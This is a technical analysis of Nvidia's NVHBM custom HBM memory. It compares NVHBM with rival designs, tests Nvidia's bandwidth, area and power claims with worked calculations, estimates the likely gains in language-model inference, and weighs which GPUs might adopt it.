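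Micron announced its plans in the same month as Marvell. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that HBM4E would give certain customers the option to customise the base die, which TSMC would manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs*. This is a large change for Micron, which makes its HBM4 base dies itself. *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Micron has since confirmed that TSMC will make the next generation.

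Samsung (2026) said in February that custom HBM samples would start reaching customers in 2027. The company has separate teams for standard and custom HBM, and has added 250 engineers for custom projects aimed at Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Korean press reports cited in TrendForce's *Samsung's Custom HBM4E Design Reportedly Aimed for Mid-2026* (2026). The same reports suggest that Samsung wants to make custom base dies in a 2-nanometre process, two generations beyond the 4-nanometre process it uses for HBM4.

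SK hynix appeared to have an early lead in winning customers. In June 2025, the Korea Economic Daily listed Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom among them and expected the first custom product in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Leads Custom HBM4E Push with NVIDIA, Microsoft* (2025). By January 2026, industry sources considered the three makers roughly level in HBM4E development. In October 2026, SK hynix was still describing custom HBM as projects under way with major customers.

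In a release carried by Design & Reuse, SK hynix defines custom HBM broadly, as HBM whose base die takes over some functions of the GPU or custom chip. It has also proposed doing calculations in the base die, which would go further than NVHBM. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM* reports the company's claim that this could speed up language-model inference by up to 5.15 times. Nvidia has announced no computing functions for the NVHBM base die. Adding them would require new software, because compilers and other tools would have to track which stack holds which data and send the work to that stack.

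### How NVHBM compares

| Design | Who designs the base die | Location of the controller | Interface to the processor | Who can build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Micron | memory stack | serial links with a consortium specification | Micron, in practice |
| Standard HBM4E | each memory maker | processor | 2,048-bit JEDEC bus | all three memory makers |
| Marvell's custom HBM | Marvell, with customers and memory makers | base die | Marvell's die-to-die link | three named partners, with no named product |
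| C-HBM4E | depends on the project | processor or base die | JEDEC bus or custom link | TSMC for the base die; DRAM supplier depends on the project |
| Memory makers' custom HBM | the memory maker, with the customer | depends on the customer | depends on the customer | usually the maker that develops it |
| NVHBM | Nvidia | base die | Nvidia's die-to-die link | several memory makers, which Nvidia hasn't named |

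NVHBM, Marvell's design and the more ambitious form of C-HBM4E all put the controller in the same place and use a private link. Counterpoint Research concludes that the architecture isn't new and that Marvell specified it earlier and in more detail. Weng calls NVHBM a "managed" form of custom HBM. These judgements are fair on the public evidence, though Nvidia may have a better controller or a more efficient link.

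The division of design work is more unusual. Memory makers have mostly led the development of custom base dies so far, while chip companies made requests, according to a researcher at KAIST, a South Korean technical university, interviewed in *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'* (박, 2026). With NVHBM, Nvidia leads the design instead. A TrendForce analyst quoted in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM* (郑, 2026) expects memory makers and chip designers to develop custom base dies together.

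The memory makers probably do more than build Nvidia's design to order, which is how Counterpoint Research describes their role. The KAIST researcher points out that a memory maker still has to connect the customer's control circuits to its own DRAM and check that the two work together. Samsung's DRAM dies differ from Micron's, so each supplier will have to do some of this work for Nvidia's common design.

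Nvidia adds to the earlier designs by planning a standard implementation that customers can buy from more than one memory maker. Marvell also works with memory makers, but it tailors the memory to each XPU. A common design would spread the cost of development and testing over more chips, but it would give each customer less control.

Nvidia also has a named customer in Annapurna Labs and, through NVLink Fusion, a rack to connect the finished chip to. Counterpoint Research considers this the real difference from Marvell: "The technology is not new. The distribution is." The multi-supplier plan remains unproven until at least two memory makers ship working stacks.

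### Customisation or standardisation?

The industry has argued about whether custom HBM is worth losing some of the benefits of a common standard. At a forum in March 2025, Nafea Bshara of Amazon Web Services warned that customisation risked "shutting the door on the other players", according to Synopsys' *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) at the AI Crossroads* (2025). He argued that standards help smaller companies compete and lower prices by allowing larger production runs. Standards also let Amazon switch to whichever memory maker has the best product that year.

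Will Chu of Marvell replied that custom HBM exists only because standards can't keep up. In December 2024, when the industry had no definition of HBM5, Sunny Kang of SK hynix had similarly seen custom HBM as the alternative. At the time, Samsung expected custom products to make up most of the HBM market by 2027 or 2028, while SK hynix expected them to become mainstream around 2029. Both companies would profit from such a shift. Tom's Hardware noted that nearly all the leading memory makers have introduced customised DRAM over the past decade, and none of it has caught on.

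Several people at the forum wanted a compromise. John Koeter of Synopsys suggested standardising the parts of HBM that customers can change, and Chu hoped that custom features would eventually become standard. Yogananda and Li cite another possible route, a 2025 proposal by Das Sharma and colleagues to attach HBM through a logic die and UCIe, an open standard for die-to-die links. In principle, any processor company could then use the same narrow interface without licensing a private one.

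NVHBM is a different compromise, a common design that one company controls. Bshara, who runs Annapurna Labs, endorsed it in Nvidia's announcement seventeen months after defending standards. His two positions are partly compatible. If several memory makers supply NVHBM, Amazon can still choose among them, and combined orders from Nvidia and its customers could allow the large production runs he wanted. But his worry about shutting out other companies still applies, because Nvidia controls access to the design, whereas any accelerator company can build a controller for standard HBM4 from JEDEC's published specification.

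## Do Nvidia's bandwidth, area and power figures add up?

Nvidia's figures are possible, but outsiders can't confirm them because Nvidia hasn't said which version of HBM4E it used for comparison. The bandwidth figure is plausible if that HBM4E ran at about 12 to 13 Gb/s per pin, but much harder to reach if it ran at 16 Gb/s. The power figure is also plausible, though it depends on which circuits Nvidia counts as memory. The area figure is the hardest to reproduce. Going by published sizes for the memory interface, a large processor die would gain about 5% to 18% more room for other circuits, while Nvidia claims 25% in one place and 30% in another.

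### The claims and their baselines

Nvidia's announcement contains three of the figures, and Nvidia's longer technical post repeats them and adds the rest.

| Quantity | Nvidia's wording | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | "up to 30% more memory bandwidth per stack" | standard HBM4E |
| Interface area | "reduces PHY and support area by up to 67%" | the JEDEC HBM4E standard |
| Processor area (first figure) | "up to 25% more compute die area" | standard HBM4E |
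| Processor area (second figure) | "up to a 30% increase in available main-die silicon" | not stated, but presumably the same |
| Area of the whole layout | "up to 80% more usable silicon across the entire layout" | not stated |
| Power | "15% lower HBM power usage" | standard HBM4E |
| Data centre capacity | "up to 15,000 additional XPUs" | a 1-gigawatt site with 2,000-watt XPUs |

Nearly all of these figures are upper limits. Even the 15% power saving is listed as "up to 15%" in the technical post's table. Nvidia also combines the bandwidth, area and power figures into a claim of 30% more performance per XPU, but that gain depends on the workload as well as the hardware.

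Counterpoint Research considers the 67% the only figure outsiders can check. It objects that Nvidia states its bandwidth, area and performance claims relative to HBM4E, which isn't shipping in volume, and that Nvidia hasn't disclosed a baseline. The baseline objection is sound, and it applies equally to the power claim, which Counterpoint doesn't list.

Amir reported that Nvidia measured NVHBM's performance against HBM4E samples. Neither of Nvidia's posts mentions samples, a test chip or any measurement, so the figures could equally come from simulations or design targets.

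### Bandwidth depends on the chosen HBM4E

A 30% gain would bring a stack to 3.3 TB/s if the baseline is 10 Gb/s per pin, or 5.3 TB/s if it is 16 Gb/s.

The choice of baseline also changes how good the same product looks. Suppose that Nvidia started from 12.8 Gb/s, so that an NVHBM stack delivers 4.3 TB/s. Its advantage would vary greatly with the standard memory a customer could buy instead:

| Speed of the standard stack | Where the speed comes from | Standard bandwidth | Advantage of a 4.3 TB/s NVHBM stack |
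|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | HBM4 products in late 2025 | 2.6 TB/s | 66% |
| 12 Gb/s | GUC's figure for HBM4E | 3.1 TB/s | 39% |
| 12.8 Gb/s | Cadence's PHY for HBM4E | 3.3 TB/s | 30% |
| 16 Gb/s | samples from Samsung and SK hynix | 4.1 TB/s | 4% |
| 17 Gb/s | Samsung's conference paper | 4.4 TB/s | −2% |

The speeds in the first three rows come from Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*, which covered a TSMC forum in November 2025. A 10 Gb/s baseline would understate HBM4E's speed, since Samsung already ships HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s. Nvidia could reasonably have chosen either of the next two speeds if it planned its comparison before the first HBM4E samples appeared in May 2026.

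Standard memory has become faster since then. Samsung will present a 48 GB HBM4E stack running at 17 Gb/s per pin at ISSCC, a chip-design conference, in February 2027, according to *삼성전자 HBM4E, 핀당 17Gbps 구현…6개월 만에 최고속도 경신* (박, 2026). The design includes circuits that check signal quality and detect brief voltage drops, so Samsung can test the stack's stability while it is still on the wafer. Conference results don't always become products, and a real package may not support the full speed. But if standard stacks reach customers at 17 Gb/s per pin, NVHBM would need about 5.7 TB/s to stay 30% ahead.

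Nvidia may itself be pushing for faster DRAM. 박 also reports that Samsung has been developing an eight-layer HBM4E stack meant to run at 17 to 18 Gb/s, reportedly at Nvidia's request. If NVHBM used DRAM of that speed and drew all of its bandwidth from it, a 30% gain would imply a baseline of 13.1 to 13.8 Gb/s, only slightly above Cadence's figure. That would make Nvidia's claim quite credible. However, 박 doesn't connect the request with NVHBM, and Nvidia could want the same memory for GPUs that use the standard bus.

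### Can the pin count confirm the 67%?

Without NVHBM's lane count, outsiders can only ask whether a 67% reduction is reasonable for a narrower link.

JEDEC's SPHBM4 has a quarter of HBM4's data connections, according to 01net's *New JEDEC® SPHBM4 Standard Enables HBM4-Class Bandwidth on Organic Substrates*. If NVHBM also had a quarter as many and its interface shrank by 67%, the circuits for each connection would be about a third larger (0.33 ÷ 0.25 = 1.32). Some growth is likely, because faster connections need more complex circuits.

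With 1,024 connections, the number in Marvell's published example, each connection's circuits would have to be about a third smaller (0.33 ÷ 0.5 = 0.66). This is also possible, because a short link between two known chips can use simpler circuits than a general memory bus. Yogananda and Li's half-width link saved even more area.

The 67% figure is therefore believable but doesn't follow from the pin count alone. Nvidia also leaves "support area" undefined. It could include the memory controller, the power circuits around the PHY, or the space designers must leave empty beside it.

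Samsung has described the same kind of saving. At the Hot Chips conference, it said the PHY is the largest block on a standard base die and has grown over successive generations of HBM, according to ServeTheHome. Samsung plans to replace the PHY with a smaller die-to-die interface and use the space this frees on the processor for computing.

### The processor die: 25% or 30%?

A 67% smaller interface gives the rest of the processor much less than 67% more room. The gain depends on how much of the die the interface originally occupied.

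Let f be the interface's share of a die whose total size stays fixed. The other circuits start with a share of 1 − f. When the interface shrinks by 67%, they gain 0.67f, so their growth is:

gain = 0.67f ÷ (1 − f)

Solving for f gives f = gain ÷ (0.67 + gain). The interface must initially occupy about 27% of the die for a 25% gain (0.25 ÷ 0.92), or about 31% for a 30% gain (0.30 ÷ 0.97).

These are large shares for an AI processor. GUC puts the PHY for one HBM4E stack at 15 square millimetres. Nvidia's Rubin has eight stacks and two large compute dies, or four stacks per die. On an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest that a chip factory can print in one exposure, four such PHYs would occupy 60 square millimetres, or 7.5% of the die.

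Samsung said at Hot Chips that the controller also takes up about 5% to 10% of the processor (권, 2026, *“HBM을 더 똑똑하게” 삼성 vs “더 높게” SK…핫칩스서 격돌*). The table applies the published figures to the same 800-square-millimetre die with four stacks. The second row uses Yogananda and Li's saving of 16.85 square millimetres per stack, and the third both shrinks the PHY and removes the controller completely.

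| Basis for the estimate | Original interface area | Share of the die | Gain for other circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUC's PHY, shrunk by 67% | 60 mm² | 7.5% | 5% |
| Yogananda and Li's model, whole controller moved | about 90 mm² | 11% | 9% |
| GUC's PHY plus Samsung's highest controller share | 140 mm² | 17.5% | 18% |
| Nvidia's first figure | 217 mm² | 27% | 25% |
| Nvidia's second figure | 247 mm² | 31% | 30% |

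The 18% estimate is probably too high. The controller logic in Yogananda and Li's model takes up far less than 10% of a large die, so Samsung's figure may already include some of the PHY. If so, the third row counts part of the PHY area twice.

More stacks per die would help Nvidia's case. With eight stacks on the same die, the method in the third row gives a gain of about 27%. But Patel and colleagues explain that HBM normally fits along only two edges of a processor, because designers need the other two for connections that leave the package. Eight stacks would therefore need four directly alongside each edge, which won't fit because a current stack is more than 10 millimetres wide and the longest edge a factory can print in one exposure is 33 millimetres.

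A smaller die could reach the same proportion more easily. Four stacks around a die of 400 square millimetres also give about 27% by this method, and some companies build accelerators from several smaller dies. Nvidia writes "up to", so it may have calculated the 25% for such a chip. If so, 25% is a best case, and a customer with very large dies should expect less.

### A larger die in the same package

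Nvidia may have assumed a larger compute die rather than one of fixed size. According to the technical post, the compute die can "expand into the newly freed space" while the package stays the same size. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* likewise describes Nvidia's diagram as showing a narrower memory interface and a larger compute die. Part of the extra area would then be additional silicon that the customer must pay for.

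Yogananda and Li's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that if a smaller interface gives the other circuits 9% more room, the die would have to grow by about 14% to bring the total gain to 25%, and by about 18% to bring it to 30%. A larger die costs more because fewer fit on each wafer, and each one is more likely to contain a defect.

The growth is also limited by current lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip and can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Only a die of up to about 750 square millimetres could therefore grow by 14%. Companies that already build the largest possible dies would benefit least from the freed package space, unless they added another die.

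Die growth might explain why the technical post gives both 25% and 30%. The 25% could refer to computing circuits alone, and the 30% to all the silicon that becomes available, including the extra at the edges. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference. It uses 25% in its announcement and in its calculation of overall performance, so 25% is the safer figure to quote.

### What does 80% more usable silicon mean?

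Nvidia's largest area claim, an 80% increase in "usable silicon across the entire layout", is also its vaguest. Nvidia attributes the increase to simpler wiring on the interposer. Taken literally, the claim would mean that the package has room for almost twice as much useful circuitry, which conflicts with the 25% and 30% gains on the main die.

If the memory connections shrank by 67% and the area for everything else grew by 80%, the formula from the previous calculation implies that the connections originally took up about 54% of the area Nvidia counted. That is far too much for a processor die, and unlikely for a whole package, where the processor and the stacks take up most of the space. The figure could conceivably apply to a wiring layer of the interposer, or to only the region around the memory interfaces.

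Simpler wiring would be useful in any case. HBM4's PHY needs more pins and more power supply lines. According to SemiAnalysis, the power lines take space from the signal wires and force them closer together. A link with fewer lanes would ease that crowding and might allow a cheaper interposer. But an interposer is mostly wiring, so freeing space on it doesn't add computing circuits unless the designer also adds or enlarges a die.

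### Power: from 15,000 XPUs to one memory stack

Nvidia hasn't published the power of an NVHBM stack in watts, but its data centre example contains enough information to estimate what it assumed. A 1-gigawatt site with 2,000-watt XPUs has room for:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 500,000 XPUs

For 515,000 XPUs to fit into the same site, each must use about 1,942 watts, 58 less than before. If that saving is 15% of the memory's power, the memory in each XPU must originally have used about 390 watts (58 ÷ 0.15), or 19% of the XPU's total.

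With eight stacks per XPU, that is about 49 watts per stack, and the saving is 7.3 watts. With twelve stacks, it would be about 32 watts per stack. The power draw of a complete HBM4E stack in watts would test this directly, but SK hynix has advertised only a relative efficiency figure for its samples.

GUC's figures allow a partial test of Nvidia's 15% figure. The PHY on the processor side uses 9 watts per stack at HBM4E's full speed, and the matching PHY on the base die probably uses a similar amount, which would bring the total to 18 watts. Cutting that by about 40% would save the required 7.3 watts, and Marvell claims a 70% cut in interface power for its own custom HBM. By this measure, Nvidia's figure is reasonable and perhaps even cautious.

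If Nvidia instead counts only the power used inside the stack, the saving would have to come mainly from the base die's PHY, which would have to use about 80% less power. Moving the controller into the stack would make this slightly harder by adding the controller's power to the stack's total. But the controller used only 0.49 watts in Yogananda and Li's model, so whether Nvidia counts the processor's PHY matters much more than whether it counts the controller. A more efficient manufacturing process for the base die could provide some of the saving, but standard HBM4E stacks can use advanced processes too.

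Nvidia's phrase "HBM power" fits either way of counting. The difference matters little to a data centre operator, who benefits equally from a watt saved on the processor or in the stack, but it matters a great deal for cooling the DRAM, because saving power on the processor side does little to lower the memory's temperature.

### Can a customer have all the gains at once?

Nvidia doesn't give the bandwidth at which NVHBM uses 15% less power. If the saving applies at the full 30% higher bandwidth, the memory uses about 35% less energy per bit (0.85 ÷ 1.3 = 0.65), which is more than the interface could easily save. In the eight-stack example, NVHBM would have to move 30% more data on 41 watts instead of 49, even though most of the remaining power goes to the DRAM dies, which Nvidia hasn't announced plans to change.

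On a more modest reading, NVHBM uses 15% less power than standard HBM4E at the same bandwidth. If power rises in proportion to bandwidth, a customer who used the 30% extra bandwidth would need about 10% more power than with standard HBM4E (0.85 × 1.3 = 1.105). The increase would be somewhat smaller in practice, because some power use, such as refreshing the memory cells, doesn't depend on bandwidth. Samsung described the same pattern across generations of HBM in its Hot Chips talk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory*, the energy per bit is falling, but total HBM power keeps rising because bandwidth grows faster.

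In the data centre example, 10% more memory power would add about 41 watts to each XPU. The site would then hold about 490,000 XPUs, which is 10,000 fewer than with standard HBM4E instead of 15,000 more. This could still be a good trade, because each XPU would have faster memory.

Filling 25% more processor area with arithmetic circuits running at the same speed would probably use far more than the 58 watts saved on memory. The designer would have to lower the clock speed, use some of the area for circuits that need less power, such as on-chip memory, or accept an XPU that uses more than 2,000 watts.

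The example also assumes that XPUs get all of the site's power, though real data centres need electricity for cooling, networking and ordinary processors. If XPUs received 70% of the power, the site would hold 350,000 of them, and the same saving would make room for about 10,500 more. The relative gain is 3% in both cases, which makes it more useful than the 15,000 figure for comparing sites of different sizes.

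## How much faster would an AI chip run?

An AI chip with NVHBM could generate text up to 30% faster, if Nvidia's bandwidth figure is accurate and memory bandwidth is the only limit on the chip's speed. Most real work would gain less. Published measurements suggest gains from about 4% for processing prompts to 22% for generating text with a 13-billion-parameter model, and larger models could come closer to 30%.

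In its technical post, Nvidia claims a "30% overall end-to-end performance increase per XPU", but its shorter announcement omits the figure. HotHardware used it to promise 30% faster AI chips in a headline, though it added "assuming it pans out that way" in the article. Nvidia named no model, workload or test for the claim, and didn't say whether "performance" means the speed one user sees, the chip's total output or the time needed to train a model.

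The cause of the gain is also unclear. The body of the technical post attributes it to NVHBM alone, but an AI-generated summary at the top attributes it to NVHBM and NVLink Fusion together, which would include the effect of the network between chips.

### Why generating text is memory-bound

A chip answers a request to a language model in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens (words or parts of words) of the prompt at once. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each step needs the model's active weights and the KV cache of the conversation so far. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound (limited by arithmetic) and decode as memory-bound. Training resembles prefill because it also processes whole sequences in parallel.

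The difference comes from how often the chip uses each value after fetching it. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A decode step for one user therefore performs about one operation per byte of weights. Operators raise this ratio by batching, or generating text for many users in the same step, so that one read of the weights serves all of them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) shows that the number of operations per byte then equals the number of sequences in the batch. In prefill, thousands of prompt tokens can share each read.

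Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because every conversation has its own. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) measured only 0.5 to 1 operation per byte in attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, at both the smallest and largest batch sizes.

Batching also helps less with mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. According to *The qs Inequality* (2026), the average number of times an expert's weights are used per read is the batch size times the share of experts that each token activates. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so a batch of 256 sequences uses each expert's weights an average of only 16 times per read.

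### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate the effect of faster memory with the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak compute) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 TB per second from memory. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ratio as 295 operations per byte. Work that does fewer operations per byte is memory-bound. A batch of 32 sequences does 32 operations per byte of weights, so on the weights it would reach at most 3.35 × 32 ≈ 107 trillion operations per second, or 11% of the chip's peak.

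With 30% more bandwidth, the threshold would fall to 227 operations per byte. Work below 227 would run 30% faster, work between 227 and 295 would speed up by less than 30%, and work above 295 would not speed up.

Nvidia's H20 supports the rule. It is a version of the H100 made to comply with US export limits, with about 15% of the H100's compute but similar or higher bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) cites deployment reports in which the H20 is about as fast as flagship GPUs in memory-bound decode, even though it is much slower at prefill.

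### How much real inference is memory-bound?

Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) took measurements on the H100 in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* and found that the main matrix calculations kept the compute units 73% to 97% busy in prefill, but only about 9% busy in decode with batches of up to eight.

Decode also takes most of the time in ordinary chat. Recasens and colleagues used requests with 161 prompt tokens and 338 answer tokens, about the average lengths in a public set of chatbot conversations. Decode took 95% to 97% of the total time, even at the largest batch that fitted in memory. At that batch size, the attention circuits spent more than half their cycles waiting for data.

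In the traces that Lau and colleagues collected, a typical request from a coding agent had about 10,000 input tokens and only 32 output tokens. Across both phases, coding agents reached 2,409 operations per byte, far above the H100's threshold, while chat peaked at 181. By this measure, chat would get the full benefit of faster memory and coding agents almost none, although an agent's decode steps remain memory-bound.

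The agent figure probably overstates the arithmetic in a well-run service. An agent sends much of the same text again at every turn, and the server can keep the KV cache for that text instead of recalculating it. Siavashi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the cache covered more than 99% of the prompt. With a short prompt and one user, the compute units were only 8% to 11% busy in prefill, about the same as in decode. Real agents add new text at each turn, so they fall between this case and one in which the server recalculates everything.

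Large services often run prefill and decode on separate machines, which makes the benefit easier to predict. NVHBM's bandwidth would be valuable in an XPU used for decode but much less so in one used for prefill. DeepSeek assigns ten times as many machines to decode as to prefill for its V3 model, according to *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division.

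### From 30% more bandwidth to a faster chip

Davies and colleagues estimate the time for one decode step as follows:

step time = the longer of (compute time) and (bytes read ÷ bandwidth) + time spent waiting for other chips

A chip with eight stacks of standard HBM4E at 3.3 TB/s each would have 26.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. If each step reads 200 GB of weights and KV cache, the reading takes about 7.6 milliseconds (200 GB ÷ 26,400 GB/s). With 30% more bandwidth, it takes about 5.8 milliseconds. Each user in the batch gets one token per step, so each user's speed rises from about 132 to 172 tokens per second.

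This assumes that the arithmetic takes less than 5.8 milliseconds and overlaps with the reading. If the arithmetic takes 7 milliseconds, the step can't be shorter than that, and the gain falls from 30% to about 8%.

Many workloads alternate between memory-bound and other work. Suppose that a chip spends 60% of its time waiting for memory. Faster memory shortens only that part:

new time = 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.86 of the old time

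The chip then completes about 16% more work in the same time. The table applies this calculation to published measurements:

| Workload | Share of time limited by memory | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal decode | 100% | 30% |
| Decode, Llama-2-13B, largest batch (Recasens and colleagues) | about 77% | 22% |
| The example above | 60% | 16% |
| Decode, OPT-1.3B, largest batch (Recasens and colleagues) | about 48% | 12% |
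| Decode, 7-billion-parameter model, one user (Chen) | about 27% | 7% |
| Prefill, 80 prompts of 512 tokens (Lau and colleagues) | about 18% | 4% |

For the two rows from Recasens and colleagues, the share is the average memory read rate divided by the peak rate, which only roughly approximates a share of time. This share rose with each increase in model size, so today's much larger models could gain more than the 13-billion-parameter one. The prefill row comes from a roofline model of the H100, in which compute-bound matrix calculations take 82% of the time. Like prefill, training would probably gain little from higher bandwidth alone.

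With one user, software can leave much of a chip's memory bandwidth unused. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) compared decode on an H100 and an L4, a cheaper GPU with less than a tenth of the bandwidth. The L4 ran at 81% of the speed its memory would allow, and the H100 at only 27%. Much of the H100's lost time went to launching thousands of small programs from the server's CPU. Launching all the programs for a step at once made the H100 26% faster, nearly the improvement Nvidia promises from NVHBM.

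In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in small mixture-of-experts models, which needed 8 to 11 times as many launches per token as ordinary models. They also compared the H100 with the H200, which has over 40% more memory bandwidth. In two small models, the GPU's working time was about the same or slightly longer on the H200, and the total time fell mainly because the H200's server had a faster CPU. These tests launched each program separately, so a large service with carefully tuned software could come much closer to the ideal case.

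### Do the gains compound?

Nvidia attributes its 30% performance gain to "compounding" improvements in bandwidth, area and power. If the bandwidth and area improvements multiplied, the gain would be about 63% (1.30 × 1.25 = 1.625). Nvidia's total is no larger than the bandwidth gain alone, as the roofline rule predicts for memory-bound work.

Extra compute does almost nothing for a chip that is waiting for data. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) raised the clock setting of an H200 by 25%, from 1,590 to 1,980 megahertz. Decode throughput typically rose by less than 0.1%, while power rose by about 9%. The chip didn't always reach the higher speed, but the result still suggests that 25% more arithmetic circuits would barely speed up decode.

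A chip that does both prefill and decode can benefit from both gains. Suppose decode takes 60% of the time and gets 30% faster, while prefill takes the other 40% and gets 25% faster because of the extra circuits. The chip would then do about 28% more work in the same time, close to Nvidia's figure. This is the best argument for Nvidia's claim, but it holds only if the extra circuits run at full speed.

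Power makes it difficult to add more arithmetic circuits. By Nvidia's figures, NVHBM saves only about 58 watts on a 2,000-watt XPU, or 3%. If the arithmetic circuits use 1,000 watts (an assumption for illustration), 25% more of them at the same speed would need another 250 watts. To stay within 2,000 watts, the designer would have to slow all of them down.

How much this limits compute depends on the voltage, because the power that circuits use for switching is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If the designer can't lower the voltage, the clock has to drop by about 15%, and compute rises by only 6%. If the voltage can fall in proportion to the clock, a 5% slower clock is enough, and compute rises by 18%. The 18% figure is optimistic, since part of a chip's power use doesn't depend on its clock. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a fivefold cut in clock speed reduced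 power during decode by only about a third.

If the chip in the 60/40 example had 6% to 18% more compute for prefill instead of 25%, it would complete about 19% to 25% more work. The gain would be even smaller on a very large processor die, where NVHBM probably frees less than 25% more area.

Power is also already scarce during prefill. On an H200 with a 600-watt limit, Ma and colleagues found that the matrix calculations in prefill ran at only 1.5 to 1.6 gigahertz, while lighter work ran at nearly 2. Decoding with small models used only 147 to 292 watts on the same kind of GPU, except when large batches produced long answers. The chip therefore has spare power mainly when more arithmetic circuits would help little.

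### Memory capacity and traffic between chips

Nvidia has announced no increase in capacity with NVHBM, and capacity determines how many users a chip can serve at once. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, needs 15.75 GB of KV cache for one user with a context of 64,000 tokens. For 32 such users, the cache and the weights together need at least 881 GB. That would take four GPUs with 288 GB each, as Nvidia's Rubin has, however fast their memory is. Lau and colleagues estimate that even with a small model of 8 billion parameters, an 80 GB H100 has room for only about 14 conversations of 32,000 tokens each.

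Spreading a model over more chips creates delays that faster memory can't remove. *FLINT* (2026) lists communication, waiting for other chips and uneven workloads among the drawbacks of adding chips just to get enough capacity. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips work together. In a 100-layer model, this adds 0.45 milliseconds to every step. If each chip still reads 200 GB per step, the gain from NVHBM falls from 30% to 28%. At 10 microseconds per exchange, the slowest case they tested, it falls to 20%.

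These delays matter more as memory gets faster, because they take up a larger share of each step. Davies and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling bandwidth from 4 TB/s per chip brought very large improvements, but that returns diminished beyond that. A chip with eight HBM4E stacks would be past that point even without NVHBM. The links between chips are also much slower than the memory. Wccftech gives Rubin's NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s, about a sixth of its memory bandwidth, and NVHBM would widen the gap unless NVLink became faster too.

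## Which chips will use NVHBM, and when?

Neither Nvidia nor Amazon has named a chip that will use NVHBM. Among Nvidia's GPUs, Feynman will most likely use it first, because Nvidia's roadmap lists it for 2028 with custom HBM. Amazon's Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, but the evidence suggests it will use standard memory, at least at launch. No company has reported shipping an NVHBM sample, so volume production before 2028 looks unlikely.

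### Nvidia's GPU roadmap

In its announcement, Nvidia describes NVHBM as "built on the same technology that NVIDIA will use for future GPUs". Those GPUs could use NVHBM itself or a similar memory with a different controller or link. Amir noted that Nvidia hasn't specified which generation will be the first.

At its GTC conference in March 2026, Nvidia set out three generations that matter here:

| GPU | Date | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Connection with NVHBM |
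|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin (sold with the Vera processor as Vera Rubin) | available now | HBM4, eight stacks | 288 GB | up to 22 TB/s | none |
| Rubin Ultra | second half of 2027 | HBM4E, 16 stacks | 1 TB | about 57 to 66 TB/s, calculated for 14 to 16 Gb/s per pin | none announced |
| Feynman | 2028 | custom HBM | not announced | not announced | likely, but only inferred |

Rubin is already in use with ordinary HBM4. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering Vera Rubin servers on 1 December 2026, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026).

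Nvidia raised its demands for Rubin's memory fairly late. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had asked suppliers for 10 Gb/s per pin, and that nobody yet knew whether they could deliver it. TrendForce thought Nvidia might drop the request if supply ran short, or use memory of different speeds in different products. Rubin's advertised bandwidth works out to about 10.7 Gb/s per pin, so the memory makers evidently met the request. Rubin Ultra's figures could still change in the same way.

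Rubin Ultra's 16 stacks would add up to 1 TB only if each held 64 GB, which takes 16 layers of DRAM. The HBM4E samples that Samsung and SK hynix have announced have 12 layers and hold 48 GB, so 16 of them would provide 768 GB. Samsung also plans 8-layer and 16-layer versions, according to 박. The fast 8-layer stack reportedly meant for Nvidia would hold 32 GB, which would give Rubin Ultra only 512 GB. Nvidia might accept less capacity in exchange for speed, or want those stacks for another product.

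Rubin Ultra, the next GPU due, would arrive at the right time to use NVHBM, but Nvidia lists the chip with HBM4E and didn't mention it when announcing NVHBM. If Rubin Ultra reuses Rubin's compute dies, which work with standard HBM, Nvidia would also have to redesign them to use NVHBM.

Feynman is the only generation that Nvidia has officially linked to custom HBM. It did so in a roadmap published five months before it introduced the name NVHBM. A year before that roadmap, Nvidia had mentioned only next-generation HBM for Feynman. Nvidia hasn't publicly connected Feynman's custom HBM to NVHBM. Hardware Compass, a Hungarian technology site, wrote the day after the August announcement that Trainium4 and Feynman could be the first chips to use NVHBM, but it gave no source for either.

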